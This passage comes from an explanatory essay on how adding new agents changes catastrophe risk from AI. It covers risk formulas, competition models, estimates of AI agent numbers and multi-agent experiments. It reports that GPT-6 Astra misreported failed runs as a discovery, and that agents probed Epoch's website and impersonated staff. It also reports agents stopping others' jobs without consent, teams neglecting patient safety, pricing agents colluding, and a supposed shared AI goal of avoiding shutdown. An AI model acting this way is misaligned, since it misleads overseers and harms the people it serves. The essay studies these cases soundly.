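If the distraction raises the risk from AI from 50% to 53%, and the newcomer's own risk is 5% and independent as before, the total rises by about 5.4 percentage points, which is more than the newcomer's own risk. A newcomer that posed no risk by itself would still add 3 points.

### Alliances between newcomers

Two kinds of agent might also succeed together where each would fail alone. For example, an AI system might supply the plans while a group of enhanced people supplied the bank accounts, passports and votes. Suppose that in the futures where both would fail alone, they have a 4% chance of succeeding together. With p at 50% and q at 5%, this adds another 1.9 percentage points, bringing the total addition to 4.4.

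Ecologists have studied a similar problem in species that people have carried to new places. *The impacts of biological invasions* describes the hypothesis of "invasional meltdown", in which one non-native species helps another to establish itself, spread or do damage. The most extensive evidence on plants suggests that this is possible but not typical. *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combined 4,415 observations from 122 experiments on interactions between non-native plants. About 70% of the interactions were neutral, 18% were competitive and 12% were helpful, and on average the plants grew 18% worse alongside each other. But the balance shifted from competition towards help as the number of non-native species increased.

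Several newcomers can harm natives more than one does, even if they do not help each other. *Native and alien species suffer from late arrival* found that native plants did worse overall with two alien neighbour species than with one, and noted that studies more often find additive harms than accelerating ones. *Thermal asymmetry and density-dependent behavioural shifts drive competitive displacement* describes American bullfrogs and mosquitofish, which both eat native tree frogs without affecting each other's hunting, so the total damage is the sum of what each does. The damage from two independent catastrophes is slightly less than the sum, because people can permanently lose control of their future only once.

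The plant studies don't show how often intelligent newcomers would cooperate. Plants can't make deals, and agents that can will probably form more alliances, against people as well as with them. The studies are more useful as evidence against the assumption that newcomers must all end up on the same side.

### Newcomers that reduce the risk from AI

A newcomer can also lower p, perhaps by helping people to solve alignment or by keeping watch on AI systems. It lowers the total risk only if this outweighs the danger it brings. Let x be the number of points by which it cuts the risk from AI, so that p′ = p − x. The marginal risk is then

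−x + q(1 − p + x)

This is negative, and the newcomer makes people safer, when

x > q(1 − p) / (1 − q)

With p at 50% and q at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.025/0.95, or about 2.6 points. The newcomer has to reduce the risk from AI from 50% to below about 47.4%. The break-even reduction is slightly larger than the 2.5 points of risk the newcomer adds, because the newcomer might still ruin any future it saves from AI.

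| Risk from AI (p) | Added by a newcomer with q = 5% if it leaves p alone | Cut in p needed to break even | Cut as a share of the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 points | 4.7 points | 47% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.6% |

*All figures are illustrations.*

The last column shows that people who think AI will almost certainly end in disaster should be the most interested in other new agents, because a newcomer would need to remove less than a hundredth of the risk from AI to be worth having on these grounds. This conflicts with the common view that other new agents are irrelevant if AI is so dangerous. Someone who thinks that AI is fairly safe has much better reasons to refuse a newcomer. If p is 5%, a newcomer that is 5% dangerous would have to eliminate the risk from AI completely to keep the total risk from rising.

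A person who puts p at 90% probably does so because alignment looks extremely hard, and clever newcomers may find it hard too. They would also have to arrive in time. And they might make AI more dangerous, since anyone clever enough to solve alignment would be clever enough to speed up AI development. Whether people would be better off with a newcomer depends on its average effect on p. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it cuts p by 10 points and a 40% chance that it raises p by 10 points. The average cut is 2 points, less than the 2.6 needed, so people would be better off without the newcomer even though it is more likely to help than to harm.

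### A third competitor

These formulas take the change in p as given. The Lotka–Volterra model of competition for resources can show where such a change might come from. Let N be the number of newcomers as a fraction of the number that the world could support if they had it to themselves. As before, a is AI's effect on people and b is people's effect on AI. Let c be the newcomer's effect on people, and k its effect on AI. The room left for each group becomes

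people: 1 − H − aA − cN

AI: 1 − A − bH − kN

and the newcomer has a similar expression of its own. If all three groups survive, each of these settles at zero. Replacing A in the first line with its value from the second gives

H = (1 − a + (ak − c)N) / (1 − ab)

With no newcomers, N is zero and the result is the same as for two groups. The newcomer affects people only through the term ak − c. It reduces AI by k, people gain a for each unit of AI lost, and the newcomer takes c from them directly. People end up with more whenever ak is greater than c.

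In the earlier illustration, AI's effect on people is 0.8, people's effect on AI is 0.4, and people settle at 0.29. Suppose a newcomer then arrives that competes mainly with AI. The effects between it and AI are 0.6 each way, and those between it and people are 0.1 each way. The newcomer's indirect benefit to people from reducing AI, ak, is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, much greater than its direct harm to them of 0.1. People therefore recover to about 0.73, while AI falls from 0.88 to 0.24.

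A newcomer that competes mainly with people has the opposite result. Suppose its effect on people is 0.8, while its effect on AI, AI's effect on it and people's effect on it are each only 0.1. AI and the newcomer barely compete with each other, so both settle at about 0.91. Each then takes 0.8 × 0.91, or 0.73, of the room that people need. Together they take about 1.45, more than the 1 available, so people disappear. With only one rival, people would have survived, at 0.29 with AI or 0.22 with the newcomer.

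| Newcomer | Effect on people (c) | Effect on AI (k) | People settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Competes mainly with AI | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Competes with both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Competes mainly with people | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 |

*All figures are illustrations. In the "competes with both" row, AI's effect on the newcomer is 0.6 and people's is 0.1.*

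A newcomer can even save people who would otherwise have died out. In the earlier case where AI's effect on people was 1.6 and people's effect on AI was 0.2, people fell to zero. Adding a newcomer like the one that competes mainly with AI, but with an effect of 0.7 on AI, would keep people at about 0.16. Mathematicians call this competitor-mediated coexistence. *Complex pattern formation driven by the interaction of stable fronts* (2018) defines it as a third competitor allowing two others to live together when they otherwise could not.

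This also happens in experiments. de Scally and McDonald (2025), in *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, grew yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* with 12 invading strains of bacteria, in pairs and in threes. One invader, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, beat the yeast when the two were alone, but when *E. coli* was also present, the yeast survived and the invader died out. The yeast had evolved alongside *E. coli* for 4,000 generations and grew just as well on food that *E. coli* had already used, while the invaders grew very poorly on it. In the terms of the model, *E. coli* had a large k and a small c. In eight of 36 three-way contests, yeast survived even though the results from pairs implied it would not.

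But *E. coli* was already established when the invaders arrived. Uplifted animals or enhanced people would arrive after AI was established, which would make it harder for them to protect anyone. The yeast also had thousands of generations to adapt to its protector.

Callaway and Pennings (2000), in *Facilitation May Buffer Competitive Effects*, found the same pattern in a Californian salt marsh. They cleared a dominant grass, a small shrub, both or neither from sets of ten plots and counted what grew there a year later. Where they removed only the grass, the shrub competed with *Spergularia*, a small annual. Where the grass remained, *Spergularia* did better with the shrub than without it, probably because the shrub held back the grass. So anyone who tested only the shrub and *Spergularia* would have concluded that the shrub was a competitor. The shrub's help was limited, though, and competition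 from the grass was by far the strongest effect in the experiment.

A third party can worsen competition between two others, as a third plant species did for many of the pairs tested in *Beyond Pairwise Interactions*. The outcome is also hard to predict. In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) simulated communities of many competing species, including some that could not have coexisted as a pair. About half of the net effects of one species on another were positive. But with errors of about 10% in the measured effects, only around half of the groups predicted to coexist would really do so in a moderately sensitive community, and only 15% in a more sensitive one.

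That is discouraging, because nobody has measured c or k for an uplifted ape or a brain emulation, even roughly. In the table, raising the newcomer's effect on people from 0.1 to 0.5 turns a large benefit into a slight loss. The model still shows that it matters whether a newcomer would want the same things as people or the same things as AI. A brain emulation needs chips and electricity, as AI does, while an enhanced person needs housing and food, as other people do.

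A newcomer that helps people by competing mainly with AI may still not leave people in charge, and it could become a rival itself. In the model, it settles at about 0.79 of its own capacity, but the model does not cover who makes decisions afterwards.

### What the formulas leave out

Both p and q treat catastrophe as a single event, although some catastrophes are much worse than others. *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes extinction from an irrecoverable collapse that some people survive, and from global disasters that threaten civilisation without ending it. Permanent rule by a few thousand enhanced people would be a catastrophe, but most of us would prefer it to extinction. If it were half as bad, the 2.5 points that a newcomer adds when p is 50% would count for 1.25. If those people seized power just before a hostile AI could, they might make the catastrophe much milder without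 changing its probability.

A government that refuses to allow uplift this year can allow it next year, once it knows more about p. If it allows uplift now, it can't easily reverse that decision, because there may soon be a few hundred talking chimpanzees who could object. Copies of an AI model that anyone can download are even harder to recall. A new kind of agent may therefore be worth postponing even if it looks slightly better than break-even today, unless its help is only useful early.

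The formulas also leave out every benefit a newcomer might bring except reducing the risk. Enhanced scientists who cured dementia, for example, would have done a great deal of good even if they didn't change p. How much extra risk that would justify depends on values, and people who expect to need the cure may judge it differently from those who don't.

This calculation treats the newcomers only as threats or helpers, although some of them would have interests of their own. Enhanced children would be people, with the same claim to a good life as anyone else. An uplifted chimpanzee would probably be able to suffer, and might understand why people had made it. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems might also deserve moral concern, and he does not assume that it is always right for humans to keep power. Under the break-even test, a newcomer could count as a success because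 people had locked it in a laboratory and made it work on alignment all day.

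## How many AI agents there could be, and which ones are rivals

The formulas for combining risks treat AI as one danger with one probability. In practice, several companies will each run a great many AI agents. How many there will be is probably relevant to anyone who worries about adding a few uplifted apes, since the AI agents are coming anyway. Nobody keeps a count of AI agents, so researchers start from the number of chips or the amount of text that AI models process. Most of the uncertainty comes from converting these figures into a number of agents or workers.

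### OpenAI's digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its hardware. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a person would process in a day's work. A token is a word or piece of a word, and 100 tokens are about 75 words.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures suggested that ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for software that calls OpenAI's models directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates to get a median of 19 trillion.

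It also had two methods for the human side, and these disagree badly. The first relies on thinking speed. People think at around 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion / 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

The second relies on software tasks that METR had timed people doing. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens:

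19 trillion / 8 million ≈ 2.4 million workers

19 trillion / 800,000 ≈ 24 million workers

The thinking-speed method assumes that one of GPT-5's tokens does as much as one token of human thought. That was false on METR's tasks, where GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in an hour. For translation, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator would. The number of workers that the same chips can match therefore depends on the kind of work, and is much higher for translators than for programmers.

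Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 70. Because the interval is so wide, the 7 million is useful mainly as an order of magnitude, and it applies only to tasks that AI can do.

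Seven million digital workers would be few compared with the world's workforce, which is hundreds of times larger, but many compared with the staff of the leading AI companies, which together employed perhaps 10,000 people. If OpenAI put all its digital workers on AI research, they would outnumber those humans by about 700 to one, though research would not necessarily go 700 times faster. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

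### The chips of 2027

A year later Jason Li at Epoch made a larger estimate, for all the AI chips that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the method:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. Its supply limits how many chips the industry can make.
2. Work out how many chips that memory could equip, expressed as equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, a recent model.
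3. Multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex.
4. Convert the agents' hours into full-time jobs.

The third step varies widely with the model and the chip. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, by Nvidia's own figures, a GB300 can run 57.5 coding agents at once and the older H200 only 1.4. Li's chips could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, the most capable ones. Stewart puts the range for Claude Fable 5 alone at 30 to 60 million, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, would allow 1.9 billion.

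The fourth step converts the number of agents into full-time workers. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The frontier agents would match the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, and the cheap agents would match those of 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. This comparison covers only hours, so it doesn't account for an agent writing code faster than any programmer but getting it wrong.

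The 7 million from 2025 and the 140 million can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the first covers a single company and was converted from tokens, while the second covers three years of the world's chip production and was converted from hours. Li's figures are also upper limits, because companies use many of their chips to train new models or for other work. If only a fifth of the chips ran frontier agents, there would be about 7 to 34 million of them.

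### Agents in use

Counts of agents actually running are much smaller and incomplete. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports about 30,000 agents running at once on the company's main internal platform in September 2026. That is less than a thousandth of Li's lower figure, though it excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers.

Industry analysts give bigger numbers. In 2025 the market-research firm IDC forecast 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028, in work sponsored by Microsoft, which sells agents. A software vendor may count an installed program that answers two emails a day as one agent, but that program would add very little to Li's count of running sessions. PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), written for investors, estimates that agents handle only about 1% of some $20 trillion of work that AI could affect. Both firms have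 customers who like to hear about growing markets, so PitchBook's low share is perhaps more informative than IDC's high forecast.

Token counts can mislead too. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. But the agents were mostly rereading text. An agent that rereads the same long file before every step uses many tokens without doing much more work, so dividing its token count by a person's would greatly overstate how many people it replaces.

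### How fast the number is growing

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fastest published growth rate for the AI population. They think current trends could support growth of about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and a model of any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run each year. For example, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens at its release in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

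More recent data also show costs falling. Stewart reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year over the past three years. A firm that is happy with last year's model can therefore run many more copies of it for the same money, but a firm that always buys the newest model gets a better agent rather than ten times as many. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to take part of the gain as better agents, since people tend to use models close to the frontier.

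Estimates based on hardware alone are much lower. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) measures how many agents the available chips can support, using an index that also reflects memory and the links between chips. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) tracks the total computing power of AI chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) tracks the computing power sold each quarter.

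| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Under 5% | Over 14 years |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (You) | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Hardware capacity to run agents (Li) | 4.6-fold | 5 to 6 months |
| AI population at a fixed level of ability (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25-fold | 2 to 3 months |

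After two years, a million agents would become 21 million at Li's rate and 625 million at MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Google's token counts provide a rough check, although they cover every use of its models, not just agents. Its monthly total rose about 100-fold between May 2024 and July 2025, from 9.7 trillion to 980 trillion tokens. Growth then slowed to about fourfold a year, which is closer to the hardware estimates, and the monthly total reached 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026.

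The number of chips and the power they draw are better guides than the number of agents to the physical resources AI takes from people. Both grow more slowly than the number of agents, because better software can fit more agents into the same data centre without using more land or electricity. The number of agents is a better guide to competition for jobs and decisions.

### What could slow it down

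Memory is the tightest constraint in Li's calculation. Agents add to the demand because they have to store long histories, which take up memory on every chip. Downing describes a memory shortage that was already getting worse in October 2026.

Chips also need buildings and power. *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026) reports unofficial results showing that American voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres in November 2026. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity. Some of that capacity would presumably go elsewhere or open late, so the limits are likely to only delay growth in the number of agents.

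The number of agents also depends on whether customers will pay for them. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But if just 20% of the new computing power earned money at current prices, revenues would have to be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Demand may not grow that fast, which would leave a glut of agents. Prices are unlikely to stay the same, though, and cheaper agents would each earn less but attract more buyers.

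Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes nearly the opposite problem, in which demand for tokens exceeds supply. The best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Shortage and surplus could easily follow one another, as they have in other industries, because companies order too many chips during a shortage and the chips all arrive at once. A shortage might even raise the number of agents while lowering their average ability.

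Progress in software could slow as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about fivefold a year over the next decade, down from tenfold or more. They also think the cost of running AIs falls at roughly the same rate. If so, the AI population would grow about 12-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

### Copies and separate rivals

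Even an exact count of AI agents would not show how many competitors people face, because a thousand copies of one model could act as a thousand separate rivals or work together as one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each newly trained model has a 2% chance of turning out hostile to people. If a thousand agents are all copies of one model, there is a 2% chance that all of them are hostile and a 98% chance that none are. If they instead run on a thousand different models, each with an independent 2% chance, about 20 will be hostile, and at least one almost certainly will be.

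The average number of hostile agents is 20 whether the thousand agents are copies of one model or all different models, but the danger differs. If overpowering people takes several hundred agents working together, the copies are the greater threat, because 20 hostile agents among the different models would be surrounded by 980 that might stop them. If one agent could do it alone, for instance by releasing a pathogen, the different models are far more dangerous. An extra copy of an existing model adds almost nothing to the chance that a hostile agent exists, but it makes the hostile side stronger if that model is hostile.

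Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Competing companies train their models on similar data by similar methods, so different models probably share some flaws. Copies of one model also receive different instructions. If one copy bargains for the buyer of a used car and another for the seller, they are two parties in a dispute over the price. The same two copies might be one party in a dispute over whether people may retrain the model they both run on. The number of parties clearly depends on what is in dispute, but how agents treat each other in practice has to be tested by experiment.

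Counting AI agents also leaves out how fast they think. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. They would be equivalent to 50 million people thinking around the clock, and would use only 6% of the company's computing power. If the copies shared a goal, people would face one rival with the workforce of a large country. Such an AI may not exist by then, but the example shows how the danger could rise while the number of rivals stayed very low.

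Most of the agents in Li's estimate would not be rivals in any strong sense. His definition describes what a chip has to do but doesn't mention goals. A session that fixes a bug and then closes has no property or goals afterwards, and it competes only with the programmer who would otherwise have fixed the bug. This kind of competition is already common. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults listed in *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. In each case, though, somebody chose to hand over the work and can take it back.

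An agent becomes more like a rival when it runs for months, controls money or computers, and has goals that can conflict with its owner's. A few thousand agents like that might matter more than 100 million coding sessions. Short sessions can still matter, though, because each can leave notes for the next. A company could, for example, run a trading strategy for years through ten-minute sessions, and the strategy would then count as one long-running agent.

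### Capable AI without agency

If the danger comes from agents, one response is to build highly capable AI that is not an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed such a design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part produces theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. They would train the AI to understand the world rather than to please or imitate people, because they fear that training it to do either could teach it to protect itself as people do.

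Such a system could also act as a guard. Before an ordinary AI agent did anything important, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the probability was too high. Adding such a system is close to the best case for marginal risk. It would not compete for anything people need, so its own risk q would be small, and it might lower the risk p from other AI.

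But the system might not stay a non-agent for long. Somebody could ask it which action would most increase a firm's profits, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and the result would be an agent. People would have a financial reason to build it, because customers pay for finished work, and a list of probabilities leaves them to do the work themselves. The proposal therefore needs rules about what people may connect the system to, as well as a good design.

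Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, offers a way to tell which systems need the strictest rules. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he looks at autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the real danger comes when a system has a high degree of all three. He would have companies stop short of that combination and build tools that lack at least one of them. His test is for AI, but it can be stretched to cover the other candidates:

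| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High in its field |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| Chatbot that answers single questions | Low | High | High |
| AI agents of late 2026 | Moderate and rising | High | High but uneven |
| First uplifted chimpanzees | High | High | Human-level at best |
| Enhanced person | High | High | Very high |

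*Rough judgements, for illustration.*

The test measures how well something could compete with people, but not whether it would want to. That makes sense for AI, whose goals are hard to check, but it makes the test less useful for comparing AI with people. In the bottom row, for example, an enhanced person scores highest overall, yet most people would rather share a planet with that person than with an AI that had the same scores. Autonomy is by far the easiest of the three properties to add later, as the question-and-answer loop shows, so a chatbot in the third row can move to the fourth in an afternoon.

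### How far agents replace staff

Epoch has used its own work to test how close the agents in the fourth row come to replacing a person. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment planning. Stewart explains that each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

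In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would accept a task only if it met all of them, so the models failed by that standard, and the missing 35% may be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. A junior researcher might also set the limit too low, but presenting the failures as a discovery would worry an employer more. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

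The newer models that failed Hong's test in November included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A test by one small research institute is weak evidence about accountancy or law, but freelance work shows a similar pattern. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work on real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an earlier model, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began.

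Running more copies would do little to fix these failures. A hundred agents that can't tell a cluttered chart from a clear one will produce a hundred cluttered charts for a person to look through. As long as people have to check the work, the supply of checkers limits how many agents a firm can use, even if it has the chips to run more. That limit disappears once a model is reliable enough at a task that nobody needs to check it. This has already happened with one of Epoch's own tasks, making basic charts, which the researchers dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. AI is therefore likely to replace people one task at a time, and quite suddenly for those who did that task.

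However, an agent can cause trouble without being a good employee. In October 2026, the same month that AI models were failing Epoch's work tasks, other agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes three such events, which happened during an outside company's evaluation of AI alignment. The agents did not obtain any private data, but breaking into a website is a well-defined task, the kind AI does best.

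## What happens when more AI agents join the existing ones

An AI agent that can break into a website may also be able to catch another agent doing so, which means new agents could be attackers or defenders.

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that even if AI systems had taken over and cared nothing for people, people would be safer among several rival AIs than under a single ruler. One AI might stop another from exterminating people because it expected its rival to gain more from the extermination. AIs that were busy with each other would also leave people time to regain some strength. Wu thinks rivals would be useful even if every AI meant well. A single ruling AI that misunderstood happiness might drug everybody, but with several AIs, the others could punish one that broke rules they had all agreed on.

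Others expect that many AI systems could shut people out as completely as one could. Countries compete and sometimes go to war, but this has done little for gorillas. Two governments can agree on a border through a forest without considering the animals that live there.

Wu's argument partly assumes its conclusion, because Wu defines multi-AI competition as a state in which no AI can destroy or control another. Wu also expects training to give different AIs a similar goal of not being switched off, and takes this as a reason to think they would be evenly matched. But that goal would also give them a common interest against people, who are most likely to switch them off. And the fisherman in the proverb is much stronger than a clam, whereas people would be much weaker than superintelligent AIs.

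### Sharing a limited resource

Adding agents can cause trouble even if none of them is hostile. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back, without knowing its capacity. If too many tried, the resource was overloaded. Johnson tested capacities from one to six, with 20 runs of 500 rounds each, and varied whether the agents used different models, learned from their results and formed groups.

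When the system's capacity was below about half the number of agents, populations that combined different models with learning overloaded it more often than the simplest agents did. Above about half, they hardly ever overloaded it, and the simplest agents did worse. The crossover came at roughly the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. Agents that could form groups usually split into two opposing groups of three and one loner, and a group of three is too many for two charging points but fits easily into four.

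Adding agents can move a system across this threshold. When seven cars share four charging points, the ratio of charging points to cars is 0.57, which favours sophisticated agents. If two more cars arrive, the ratio falls to 0.44 and sophistication becomes a disadvantage.

The comparison is unfair to the sophisticated agents, though, because only the simplest agents were given the right probability in advance. Johnson's simplest agents try to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With one charging point and seven cars, each tries one time in seven on average, which overloads the system in about 26% of rounds. The most sophisticated agents overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, but this difference may be due as much to the value of knowing the capacity as to the danger of intelligence. Johnson also reports that some agents did very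 well despite the overloads, winning 84.2% of the time, but holding back from an overloaded resource counts as a win, so most of those wins brought points and no electricity.

The models were also tiny by current standards. However, Johnson cites a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same game, and the more capable models did worse.

Agents can fail because they are too similar, as well as because they differ. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents with eight jobs to complete. Groups running on a model called Sol completed six on average. When each agent received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to about 5.1. The different numbers apparently helped by giving identical agents a reason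 to behave differently. Groups running on Gemini also did best with different numbers, while Haiku agents all made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary office life. It compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The study covered 77 scenarios and up to five frontier models, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

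| Task | Model | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (% of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 30 | 64 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 12 | 32 |
| Getting code approved before a deadline (% of best possible value) | Opus 5 | 81 | 92 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 78 | 93 |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic (% handled successfully) | Opus 5 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

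In the fourth task, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some of the failure came from rivalry between agents. When agents shared a computing budget, those running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. But much of the failure came from agents doing too little or acting too soon. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often confirmed an order before reading the message with the special request.

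Paliskara and colleagues solved the clinic problem by telling the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams then handled 95.3% of patients successfully, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. A few sentences of instruction would probably not have resolved a deep conflict of interest, so the problem was mainly poor coordination among tools.

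That is good news for patients, but it means that people can't rely on AI agents being too disorganised to threaten them. The other obvious remedy, letting a single agent run everything, would give up the balance of power that Wu hopes for. Companies may still choose a single agent if it does the work better.

### Teams that leave safety to someone else

A team of well-behaved agents can also behave worse than any of its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect across 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules, partly because aligned agents failed to correct misaligned ones.

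*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The study compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model, and repeated each set-up about 30 times.

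Smarter agents did not consistently form more dangerous teams across the two tasks. In the first, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was largest, at 59 percentage points, with Mythos Preview, the most capable of five Claude models. It was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

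The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, which also makes a person in a crowd less likely to help a stranger. Each agent kept to its own part of the program. The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap was only about four points. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

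Telling the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions mentioned safety. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Srinivasan and colleagues found that this brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task and close to it on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, which stayed eight points behind.

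None of these agents was competing with the patients, but the study is evidence against the idea that more AI systems automatically means more supervision.

### Collusion in markets

Markets test more directly whether AI rivals leave room for people, because customers gain when sellers compete and lose when sellers cooperate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The agents could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. In 21 runs with each of two prompts, they charged more than the competitive price, the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. When the researchers reset a run and inserted a worry about price wars into one agent's notes, the agent raised its price,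 so such worries probably contributed to the high prices.

Adding sellers should make collusion harder to sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and more than 2,000 hours of computing.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar, patient agents | 22% |
| Three | 36% |
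| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |
| Two, one patient and one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| One agent and one simpler learning program | 2–8% |
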